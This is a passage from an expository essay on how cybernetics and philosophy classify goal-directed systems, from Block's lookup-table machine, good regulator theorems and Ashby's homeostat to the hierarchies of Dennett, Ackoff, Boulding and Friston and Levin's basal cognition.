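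The 1943 essay uses "predictive" both for where an animal goes and for how it gets there. Heading for the meeting point is behaviour, whereas extrapolating a path happens inside the animal. The robber fly is predictive if the word names the behaviour. If it names the mechanism, the robber fly's flights give no reason to call it predictive, though the dragonfly's probably do. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the amoeba as non-predictive because there was no evidence that it extrapolates, so they seem to have meant the mechanism.

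An experimenter can test for extrapolation by hiding the target, but the test is informative only if the target changes course while hidden, in a way the animal could have foreseen. If a mouse runs behind a hedge and keeps going straight, a cat already on a constant bearing will catch it without extrapolating, by running straight on as well. A ball that rises behind a screen and comes down again is a suitable target.

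### Block's table of answers

The American philosopher Ned Block gave a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticising a view based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the view so that it didn't depend on how gullible the judge was. In the improved version, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because someone who is paralysed, or has a reason to play dumb, can still be intelligent.

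Block then described a machine that meets this definition. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, provided that one party's contributions are all sensible. They might decide what is sensible by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that conversation. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it replies sensibly to everything.

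Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. His moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its list had come into existence by accident, because it would still only look things up.

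A lookup table could also behave like a predictive machine in the 1943 tree. Suppose an anti-aircraft predictor receives an aircraft's last ten positions, each to the nearest of 100 values. Engineers could calculate the right aiming point for every possible track and store the answers. From outside, the gun would lead its target like any other predictive machine, but it would not extrapolate, because the engineers had already done this for every track.

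Block's machine is a bigger problem for a classification by behaviour than for functionalism. For a functionalist, a belief has to play the right causal role. If Aunt Bertha believes that her nephew's train is late, the belief affects what she says about dinner, the railways and her nephew. If she then hears that he has arrived, all these answers change together. The machine stores the answers as separate entries in a list, and no single state has the causal role of the belief. The functionalist can therefore agree with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but a pure behaviourist can't, because the machine's behaviour meets his criterion for intelligence.

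Block thought his argument would help critics of functionalism. These critics had imagined a body controlled by a crowd of tiny people who copy the functional organisation of a human mind. Some functionalists replied that an inner difference can't matter to intelligence if it never affects behaviour. If the table machine is unintelligent, they can't use that reply. Losing this defence doesn't refute functionalism.

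Block does not require other intelligent creatures to think as we do. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. In his view, many kinds of process can produce intelligent behaviour, but not one as simple as looking up stored sentences.

### Could such a machine exist?

The obvious reply is that the machine would have to store too many conversations. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's test contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each remark in a branching tree, but if half of the sentences are the judge's, the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

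Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That seems right. But someone who classifies real systems wants evidence, and then the size of the table matters a lot. No object in our universe could hold the table for an hour's conversation, so if a machine does well for an hour with remarks that nobody chose in advance, we can be practically certain that it isn't Block's machine. We can be less sure that the gun doesn't use a table, because its table needs far fewer entries, about 10²⁰, and a cruder one would be practical. The size of the table is still some evidence that the gun uses a rule, because a rule that extends the aircraft's course in a straight line needs only a subtraction and an addition.

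Another reply is that testing the machine under other conditions would reveal its lack of intelligence. For example, it can't discuss this morning's news, because its programmers finished their work before the events took place. Block answers that a castaway can be intelligent and know nothing of recent events. No question can defeat his machine, because by definition its list contains an answer to every possible remark. But no real table is complete, so an unusual question is a good way to expose a machine that relies on one. A predictor that had stored only the tracks of straight and gently turning aircraft would fail at the first sharp zigzag, while one that used a suitable rule might still predict the path.

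Critics can also object that the list runs out after an hour. Block points out that people can't go on for ever either, because they die. If we say that they could if it weren't for death, fatigue and limited memory, we have begun to describe the mechanisms of the mind, which a behaviourist mustn't do.

Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition the condition that the system must give sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. This excludes the table, but Block points out that the condition is about internal processing, so accepting it means accepting his main point. He also thinks the condition may exclude too much, because human thinking might only postpone an exponential search for long enough to be useful, rather than avoid it.

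### Must a good regulator be a model?

Behaviour may limit which mechanisms could produce it, even if it doesn't determine the mechanism. The best-known argument for this is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). They consider a regulator whose actions combine with the states of a system to produce outcomes. They measure success by entropy, which is how widely the outcomes are spread. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. The best regulator makes the entropy as small as possible.

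Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. If the two outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. By shifting towards the action that leads to the more likely outcome, the regulator might change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. A regulator that can still improve in this way isn't optimal, so an optimal one must get a single outcome from each state. If it still varies its actions within a state, we can keep just one of them without changing the outcome. The regulator's action then depends only on the state of the system.

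Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states. They call such a regulator a model of the system. They admit that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

A heater that runs at full power when it is cold outside, at half power when it is mild, and not at all when it is hot would be a rough model of the weather. Its power is a function of the weather, but a function can also give the same value every time. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weathers as long as its door is shut, the best regulator always keeps the door shut, and this also counts as a "model" of the weather.

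In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth also objects that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, so a device that merely repeats its input would count as a model. The proof doesn't involve working out the state from incomplete information, which is what most people mean by modelling.

Wentworth gives conditions under which an optimal regulator would have to store a model. The regulator receives some information now and some later, must store as little as possible in between, and faces one of many tasks, depending on the later information. For example, a ship's officer might see the charts in the morning, have to keep his notes as short as possible, and learn in the evening which harbour to make for. If any harbour is possible, the notes must contain everything in the charts that could affect the choice of course. Wentworth proves that under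 his conditions the stored information is equivalent to the probabilities the regulator should assign to each state of the system. Behaviour alone doesn't establish that a regulator stores as little as possible, because that condition concerns its internal workings.

### A thermostat with beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker idea of having a model. An observer chooses a set of good states for the agent and its environment together. The agent is a good regulator if there is a collection of good states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

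Suppose a thermostat has just two internal states, on and off. The room warms by one degree a minute when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees, switches on at 19, and otherwise stays as it is. The good temperatures are 19 to 21. When the thermostat is on, the room is always at 19 or 20, and when it is off, the room is always at 20 or 21.

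An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 and heated it for a minute would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then read 21, they would adopt a belief that allowed 21, which matches the thermostat switching off. If it read 20, they would know the exact temperature. The thermostat stays on, which still means 19 or 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget what it doesn't need.

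Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation is possible if and only if the agent is a good regulator. The theorem applies whether the agent regulates its surroundings or itself, and it doesn't require the agent to sense everything. The proof is for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

The model may also be trivial. A doorstop succeeds by staying where it is, so an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere acceptable. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that depend on what he finds. Virgo and colleagues think that most interesting systems lie between the two, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They emphasise that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the interpretation, and they base their idea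 of a model on Dennett's intentional stance. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether a dragonfly extrapolates or follows a rule, because an observer can describe the dragonfly as having a model if either method regulates successfully.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) get a stronger result in *General agents contain world models* by assuming much more about behaviour. Their agent can pursue many goals, including long sequences of them. They define a world model as the approximate probabilities that an action taken in one state will lead to a particular next state. They prove that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can work out these probabilities.

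Suppose a lever opens a door on some unknown proportion of pulls. We tell an agent either to press a red button and then get at most 30 openings in 100 pulls, or to press a green button and then get more than 30. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. We repeat the offer with 40, 50 and so on in place of 30. We can estimate how often the lever works from the number at which the agent changes buttons, without looking inside the agent or pulling the lever ourselves.

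Let P be the true probability, n the greatest number of successive steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of 501. So an agent that manages long tasks fairly well must reflect the common facts about its environment quite accurately. But for a rare event with a P of 0.01, the limit at 51 steps is about 0.021, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

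The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state, and that its choices contain no randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to partial observation and to stochastic cases.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they had trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

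A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only goals that it must achieve with its next action, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it achieves those goals perfectly. A robber fly isn't quite such an agent, since its hunt takes many steps. But the main theorem doesn't apply to it either, because the proof requires a far wider range of goals than chasing prey by one steering rule.

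The result does not refute Block's argument either. The proof uses only what the agent would do in each situation for each goal, so it also applies to a gigantic table of correct actions. That table would contain a world model in the sense that someone could extract the probabilities from it, although nothing inside the table would use them to plan. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. Competence at many long tasks is therefore evidence about what information a system contains, but not about how it processes that information.

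### Which divisions can an outsider read?

The divisions of the 1943 tree differ in how much they demand of the observer.

| Division | What an outsider can do | What may need evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Cut off the incoming energy and see whether the behaviour continues | Where the energy is stored, if the supply can't be cut off |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Disturb a suspected goal and see whether the system resists | Where the sensors are, to tell a control system from a marble in a bowl |
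| With or without feedback | Move the target after the act has begun | Which part of the system makes the correction |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Hide the target, or make it move in an unusual way | Whether the system extrapolates or follows a simpler rule |
| Order of prediction | Vary the number of moving objects | How many paths the system represents |

Feedback is the easiest feature to infer from behaviour. If an experimenter shifts the frog in the middle of the snake's strike and the strike doesn't change, the snake isn't using feedback to correct it. Timing can also show that a system acts before there is any error to correct. Conant and Ashby describe a cow in a stream of ice-cold air whose blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. From the temperature alone, an outsider can tell that the cow acts before its blood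 cools, but not whether its brain calculates the coming loss of heat or just responds to cold skin with a fixed reflex.

Behaviour is even weaker evidence for the order of prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues doubted that a dog's nervous system allows third-order predictions. If a dog running along a moving platform learned to catch balls thrown from a moving cart, it would be dealing with several paths at once. But it might do so by keeping the ball's bearing constant, without predicting any of the paths.

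## How were learning, choice of goals and reflection added?

The 1943 tree stops at prediction. It doesn't distinguish systems by whether they learn or can change their goals. Wiener and several later writers proposed schemes that make these distinctions. These schemes classify people in fairly similar ways, but differ much more on bacteria and chess programs.

### Correcting an action and changing a policy

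Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, separated feedback about single actions from feedback about whole policies. Someone picking up a pencil only has to sense how far his hand still has to go. A rat learning a maze has to register whether its general plan worked, so that it can change the plan. Borrowing a term from Bertrand Russell, Wiener said that the rat's feedback is of a higher "logical type". In the control engineer's ordinary feedback, information about past performance only supplies numbers for correcting the next movement. Wiener was willing to call the process learning if that information can change "the general method and pattern of performance".

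One of his examples was a telephone exchange, built by the Dutch firm Philips, that kept a record of past calls and provided better service for the connections a caller used most. An ordinary automatic exchange uses as much equipment to connect a caller with a friend he rings three times a day as with a stranger.

Wiener also imagined a gun that learns. Existing anti-aircraft predictors relied on fixed statistics about how aircraft fly, or let the gunner choose between a few sets. The new gun would collect statistics on the aircraft it was tracking, work out a prediction rule from them, and aim by that rule. A fast process would aim the gun while a slower one changed how the fast one worked. As far as Wiener knew, nobody had built such a gun. The 1943 tree would put the old and new guns in the same class, because both extrapolate.

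In his 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener gave a working example, a draughts program from IBM's laboratories. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of features, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest score. With fixed weights it would not have been a learning machine, but at times it stopped playing and recalculated the weights to better separate won games from lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Someone watching a single game couldn't tell whether the program could learn. They would have to present the same position again after many games and see whether the program handled it better.

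Wiener suggested how a nervous system might change its own policies. A steer that has touched an electric fence once or twice avoids it on sight. Wiener supposed that a strong event such as a shock sends out a general signal, like a fire siren, which alters only the nerve pathways carrying messages at about that time. The pathway from the sight of the fence would then become linked with withdrawal. He called this only a conjecture.

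Wiener was more confident that anatomy limits learning. An ant has little room for a complex nervous system, and metamorphosis rebuilds its body so thoroughly that he doubted much memory could survive. He concluded that ants have little opportunity to learn. Biologists have since found that foraging ants learn routes and landmarks, so judging an animal by its structure can be just as misleading as judging it by a single performance.

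### Ashby's second loop

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a kitten learns to behave sensibly near a fire when its first reactions are chaotic. Something inside the kitten has to make the right changes to its nervous system, because nobody makes them from outside.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) started from what he called "essential variables", quantities that are closely linked with survival and with one another. Systolic blood pressure is an example, since a man soon dies if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. An animal survives as long as all its essential variables stay within certain limits. An observer can find them by disturbing one quantity after another. The animal recovers after a large change in an inessential variable, but a large change in an essential one leads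 to greater and greater departures from normal.

Ashby then described a system with two loops. The first corrects errors in the ordinary way. The second acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. It then changes the first loop's parameters, more or less at random, until the system finds parameters that keep the essential variables within their limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

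The light-guided machine described earlier, which turns back by k times its error at each step, can show how this works. With k at 2.5, its error grew from 10 degrees to 50.6 in four steps. Suppose we add a rule that the machine picks a new k at random whenever its error is more than 45 degrees. If it picks −0.5, it turns the wrong way and the error grows to 75.9, so it picks again. If it now picks 0.6, the error falls to 30.4, then 12.2, then 4.9. The machine keeps this value without trying others that might work better, because its error stays below 45 degrees.

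In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop changes the reference value of a lower one, whereas Ashby's second loop changes how the lower loop responds. The limits that trigger Ashby's change stay fixed.

### What the homeostat did

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the idea. The British Library (2016) traces its development to his notebook entry of 19 November 1946 and reports that he made it from military surplus parts. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, moving their magnets. The connection settings determined how strongly each unit affected the others and in which direction. With some settings, the magnets returned to the centre when pushed, but with others they swung away faster and faster.

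Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, whose electrical values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch began to move through its positions, and the switch stopped once the magnet came back. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations.

| What Ashby did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reversed a unit's connection to itself, twice | The first new setting restored stability after one reversal. After the other, three settings failed and the fourth worked |
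| Reversed the effect of one unit on another | The switch found a setting that reversed the effect in the opposite direction, which compensated |
| Tied two magnets together with a glass fibre | The machine became unstable, then found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. It became unstable again when he removed the fibre |
| Pushed a third magnet to an extreme position whenever the second moved the same way as the first | After two such "punishments", the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it did so again in two later tests |

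The glass fibre test is the most interesting of these because Ashby hadn't thought of it when he designed the machine. The new settings suited the altered machine so closely that they failed when he restored it to normal. He compared the machine to an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but it would then change its own connections until it found some that levelled the aircraft.

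Ashby thought that animals learn in the same way. In an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, a rat on an electrified grid jumped, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. The homeostat does something similar, but it switches between switch positions instead of actions.

Random search becomes very slow in large systems. Suppose a system has 20 units, each with two possible settings, and is stable only when all 20 are right at once. Random search will need about a million tries on average, or 12 days at one try a second. If each unit could find its own setting and keep it, the system would typically need about six tries. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a light-seeking robot with a homeostat inside and found that more units meant a longer search. A system may also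 have no stable state to find. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a set of critical notes, objects to Ashby's later claim that every isolated, determinate system goes towards equilibrium, because some chaotic systems wander indefinitely.

### Has the homeostat learned?

Ashby claimed that living organisms must be ultrastable. He argued that an animal that switches from one regular way of behaving to another must contain parameters that jump between constant values. For example, if a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and quickens it in every test on the next, something must have stayed constant during each day and changed overnight.

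This is a good argument that something inside the animal changed, but it doesn't show that the animal found the new value by random trial, which Ashby assumed. He defined trial and error so that each new trial is different from the last but no better. The draughts program doesn't fit this definition, because it calculates better weights from the results of its games. A kitten might also learn partly in this way.

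Whether the homeostat has learned depends on how we describe it. If we watch only the magnets, it seems to have replaced one way of behaving with another, but if we also count the switches among its variables, it is a single machine that has followed the same fixed laws throughout. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on Ashby's work, traces this ambiguity to the different timescales of the two loops, since a parameter is just a variable that changes slowly or rarely.

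The behaviour of *E. coli* is hard to classify in practice. The bacterium swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a nearly random new direction. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving. An observer can reasonably treat its direction as a parameter, in which case the bacterium keeps trying new settings until one works, much like the homeostat, or as just part of its movement, in which case it is correcting its course by a fixed rule.

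### Where the testing takes place

Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance involves treating systems as rational agents, also ranked creatures by how they find out which actions work. He set out the scheme in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Suppose foxes live beside a pond that freezes in winter.

- A Darwinian creature has fixed responses. Foxes whose genes make them walk on thin ice drown, and the others leave more offspring. Natural selection does the testing, and no individual fox has to learn anything.
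- A Skinnerian creature, which Dennett named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, tries different actions and repeats those that bring rewards. One fox falls in, scrambles out and stays off the ice from then on.
- A Popperian creature tests an action in some kind of inner model first, and so may avoid the ice without ever having fallen in. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.
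- A Gregorian creature also uses tools for thinking that others have made, including words. Dennett named it after the psychologist Richard Gregory. A person at the pond can read a warning sign or look up how thick ice has to be to bear his weight.

A creature's level depends on whether testing takes place in its lineage, in its own actions, in its inner model, or with the help of its culture. At each higher level, mistakes do less harm. The homeostat is close to a Skinnerian creature, though it only drops settings that fail and has no reward to pursue.

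Dennett included mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates in the Popperian class, because he thought they use what they know to sort through their options before acting. There is some evidence for this in rats. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without any reward and then began to put food at the end. Within a day or so of finding the food, these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They must have learned the layout before there was any reward for using it, which counts against a purely Skinnerian account. The result is weaker evidence for a Popperian account, because the rats may not have imagined the alternative routes before choosing one.

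Dennett described Gregorian creatures as a subset of a subset of a subset of Darwinian ones. This nesting may fit the history of animals, but a machine can look ahead without being able to learn. A chess program that examines possible moves and rejects those that would lose the queen tests actions before taking them, which makes it Popperian within chess. If its programmers fixed its scoring rules, it can do this in its thousandth game exactly as it did in its first, without the learning that would make it Skinnerian.

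### Choosing between goals

None of these abilities requires a system to choose its own goal. The homeostat always acts to bring its magnets back from their limits, and Ashby thought that an animal's species determines its essential variables and their limits.

Ashby showed how easily something outside a system can change its goal. Suppose an ultrastable controller always keeps its input between 0 and 10. A sensor measures the height, a, of the water in a tank relative to a mark, and sends the controller 5a − 20. The controller will then keep the water 4 to 6 units above the mark. If someone adjusts the sensor to send 5a + 5 instead, the controller will keep the water within one unit of the mark. From outside, its goal seems to have changed from 5 units above the mark to the mark itself, although the controller works just as before. Ashby suggested that a sex hormone might redirect an animal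 in a similar way. Switching a single quantity on or off could be enough to change the animal's goal, however complicated the resulting behaviour.

The American systems theorist Russell Ackoff and the Australian psychologist Fred Emery made the choice of goals central to their book *On Purposeful Systems* (1972). Ackoff had defined most of the ranks a year earlier in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*.

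| Rank | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | React to each event in one fixed way that restores the same state | A thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | Try different responses until one produces a particular outcome | An electronic "rat" that turns whenever it hits a wall of a maze |
| Purposive | Pursue different goals in different conditions, without choosing between them | A computer that plays noughts and crosses or draughts, as instructed |
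| Purposeful | Change its goals even though conditions stay the same | A person |
| Ideal-seeking | Choose each new goal to get closer to an end it can never fully reach | A person who pursues perfect knowledge |

Ackoff and Emery called a system "purposeful" only if it selected its ends as well as its means. This sense is much narrower than in 1943, when Rosenblueth and colleagues applied the word to a torpedo.

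An outside observer can't easily tell whether a system meets this requirement. Suppose a maze has food in one arm and water in the other. If a rat goes to the food on Monday and the water on Tuesday, it may have changed its goal freely, or it may have been thirstier on Tuesday. An experimenter can keep the maze the same but not everything inside the rat. Ashby had already pointed out that a fully determinate machine seems to change spontaneously if an observer can't see its step-like parameters. If everything inside such a machine did stay the same, it would always make the same choice.

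Ackoff and Emery treated choice probabilistically, describing it by how likely the chooser is to take each course of action, how efficiently each course leads to an outcome, and how much the chooser values that outcome. If an experimenter makes the food harder to reach, a rat that weighs one end against another should go to the water more often, by an amount that depends on how hungry it is. This result would show that the rat weighs its ends, but not that it could adopt a new one.

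### Systems that know about themselves

The economist Kenneth Boulding included self-knowledge in a much broader ranking of systems, with nine levels. In *General Systems Theory*, Boulding (1956) wanted to help specialists in different sciences recognise when they were working on similar problems. He hoped the ranking would also reveal gaps in their theories, as the periodic table had pointed chemists towards undiscovered elements.

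| Level | Typical example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frameworks | The arrangement of atoms in a crystal | Static structure |
| 2. Clockworks | The solar system | Predetermined movement |
| 3. Control systems | A thermostat | Use of information to maintain a setting |
| 4. Open systems | A cell | Self-maintenance and reproduction |
| 5. Genetic and societal systems | A plant | Division of labour between cells |
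| 6. Animals | A dog | Mobility, specialised senses and an inner picture of the world |
| 7. Human beings | A person | Self-consciousness and language |
| 8. Social organisations | A firm | Roles linked by communication |
| 9. Transcendental systems | Ultimate questions | Things that may be unknowable |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is relevant to the problem of the marble and the bowl. Boulding pointed out that a thermostat maintains whatever temperature someone sets within its range, so the system's laws alone don't determine its resting point. A thermostat also has to transmit information to work. Ashby, by contrast, called even a pendulum goal-seeking.

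Boulding meant each level to include those below it, but the meaning of "include" changes at level 8. Levels 1 to 7 mostly add new abilities to an individual. An animal, for example, can maintain itself and reproduce, as a cell can. Level 8 treats a group as the individual. A firm has people as parts, but that doesn't make the firm self-conscious. An ant colony also has a division of roles, although none of its members has human language.

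At level 7, a person knows things and also knows that he knows them. This requires more than feedback about policies, which the homeostat has: it changes its settings but contains no description of them. A person who often loses his temper can describe the habit, decide to count to ten before he answers, and later judge whether the rule has helped.

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues approached self-knowledge through physics. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses "particle" for anything with a boundary between its internal states and the states outside it. The boundary has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and may have active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Once we know the history of the boundary, knowing what happened inside gives no further information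 about what happened outside. The paper then draws three distinctions.

Active particles have active states, which inert particles lack. Random fluctuations affect dissipative particles but not conservative ones, usually because conservative particles are large enough for the fluctuations to average out. In an ordinary particle, active states affect internal states directly, but in a strange particle they do so only through the senses. A strange particle therefore has to infer both what it is doing and what is happening outside from the effects on its senses.

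Friston and colleagues think that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour, because these particles look as if they have beliefs about their own actions. For example, a person in an unfamiliar rowing boat may notice from the passing bank that he is pulling harder with one arm than with the other. He learns about his own action in the same way as he learns about the current. Friston and colleagues also describe the likely actions of active, conservative particles as if they reduced both uncertainty about the world and the risk of sensations that would be unusual for that kind of particle. On this description, someone who has lost his keys in a dark room might turn on the light before searching.

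By these definitions, a thermostat might be strange. It is large enough that random fluctuations matter little, and its switch affects its internal mechanism only by warming the room, which warms the sensor. If so, strangeness may be necessary for self-knowledge but can't be enough, because a thermostat has nothing like a person's ability to describe his own habits.

### One scale or several?

The following table places five systems in each scheme. The chess program looks ahead but doesn't learn from its games. Boulding assigned most of the places in his row, though not the chess program's. Many of the other entries apply a scheme's rules to cases its authors may not have considered.

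| Scheme | Thermostat | Bacterium | Rat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Corrects its output | Corrects its course | Changes its policies | Answers each move by a fixed policy | Changes policies |
| Ashby | Stable | Arguably ultrastable | Ultrastable | Not ultrastable | Ultrastable |
| Boulding | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 3 | Level 7 |
| Ackoff and Emery | State-maintaining | Goal-seeking | Purposive, perhaps purposeful | Goal-seeking | Purposeful and able to seek ideals |
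| Dennett | Outside the scheme | Darwinian | Probably Popperian | Popperian within chess | Gregorian |
| Friston and colleagues | Active, possibly strange | Active and dissipative | Active, probably strange | Depends on where we draw its boundary | Active and strange |

The schemes rank some of the systems differently. Boulding puts the bacterium above the chess program because the bacterium maintains and reproduces itself, while Dennett's rule puts the program higher because the program tests its moves before making them. The thermostat isn't always last either. If it is a strange particle, it has a property that the bacterium lacks, since Friston and colleagues define strange particles as conservative, which excludes a bacterium because it is small enough for random collisions to knock it off course. The schemes may look like versions of one scale because every row has the person at or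 near the top and the rat above the bacterium.

These differences arise because the schemes rank different things. Wiener and Ashby rank control and learning, while Ackoff and Emery rank the choice of ends. Dennett ranks ways of testing actions, with the use of borrowed tools at the top. Boulding ranks the organisation of whole systems, and Powers ranks systems by the kind of quantity they control. Friston and colleagues are concerned with what a system could infer about itself. Someone could combine all of these into a single score, but they would have to choose how much weight to give self-maintenance and looking ahead, because nothing in the behaviour of the bacterium or the chess program determines those weights. The order of the two systems would depend on that choice.

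Some of the steps depend on one another. A system can't change its policy in response to results without information about them, so policy feedback requires some simpler kind of feedback. By Ackoff and Emery's definition, a system can't seek ideals unless it can choose its ends. Other abilities occur separately. The chess program looks ahead without learning, and the draughts program learns without having to keep itself alive.

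Self-description and choice of goals can also occur separately. A programmer can write a chess program that prints all of its own code. The program would describe itself more completely than any person could, but it still couldn't choose losing as its goal. A rat that leaves its food to look for water has changed its goal, but there is no sign that it can describe either goal.

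## What does the scheme show about cells and tissues without brains?

A salamander can regrow a leg cut at any point, and the growth stops when the leg is complete. The cells that rebuild the leg reach the same result from different starting points and compensate for damage, so they show the plasticity and persistence that philosophers used to define goals. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, therefore puts cells and tissues in the same classification as whole animals. His work belongs to basal cognition, the study of memory, decision-making and problem solving in cells, tissues and organisms without nervous systems. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) redrew the 1943 tree as a continuum from the simplest mechanisms to complex thought.

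### From branches to a continuum

Levin argues that every ability evolved from simpler ones, and that no parents without cognition ever produced a child that suddenly had it. He infers that no sharp line separates real cognition from mere mechanism, and that we should ask how much cognition a system has and of what kind. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) develops this idea into a research programme. The table lists what the two papers change or add.

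| | The 1943 essay | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Single acts, such as a snake's strike | Whole systems and the parts inside them |
| Divisions | Yes-or-no questions | Degrees, with no sharp lines |
| Typical goal | Reaching an object | Maintaining or restoring a state, such as the shape of a body |
| Where behaviour takes place | Ordinary space | Also body shape, physiology and gene activity |
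| Memory and learning | No place in the tree | Steps between simple regulation and complex thought |
| Highest ability | Predicting several paths at once | Working towards goals that are far away in space and time |
| What decides a system's place | What an observer can detect from outside | Which description gives the most efficient prediction and control |

Levin keeps the cybernetic idea of a goal as a state that feedback maintains or restores, and he leaves consciousness almost entirely aside. His biggest change is to what counts as an individual. Rosenblueth and colleagues let the observer decide where an object ends, whereas Levin counts any set of parts as an individual if they work together towards a goal of their own. A swarm, an animal, an organ and a cell can all be individuals at once, and their goals may conflict. For example, while a woman plans her holiday, the cells around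 a cut on her finger are closing it, and Levin's scheme classifies her and that patch of skin separately.

Levin also suggests the order in which these abilities evolved: regulation, the search for information, memory, anticipation, and finally goals on a larger scale. Extra chemical steps between a cell's sensors and its responses delay the responses, and this delay preserves a trace of the past. Delay only caused trouble in the steering machine described earlier, but a bacterium swimming towards food uses it to compare the present concentration with a slightly earlier one.

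### Test, operate, test, exit

The basic unit of Levin's continuum is a loop that psychologists call TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". The system compares the present state with a set point, acts to reduce the difference, compares again, and stops when the difference is gone.

Suppose a salamander's leg should be 40 mm long, and one animal has lost 30 mm of its leg while another has lost 10 mm. A fixed programme that always added 20 mm would leave the first leg at 30 mm and the second at 50 mm, while a TOTE loop would bring both to 40 mm. A real leg also needs the right parts in the right order, so the loop would have to test more than length.

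A loop of this kind can reach the same end by different means. A kidney tubule in a newt normally has a ring of eight to ten cells around its channel. When experimenters make the cells much larger, fewer of them form the ring, and if the cells are large enough, a single one bends round on itself. The channel still has its usual width. Someone who knew only how ten cells coordinate would not have predicted that one cell could form the channel by bending.

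No single cell is as long as a leg, so Levin argues that the set point must belong to the group. Many cells share electrical signals through gap junctions, which are channels between the insides of neighbouring cells. He thinks that cells connected this way act on the same information and so behave as one larger individual. His evidence includes embryos in which experimenters disturbed the signals that distinguish left from right. All the cells in a region still adopted the same identity, although whether they became left or right was random. If a hundred cells had each become left or right at random, the chance of them all matching would have been about one in 6 × 10²⁹.

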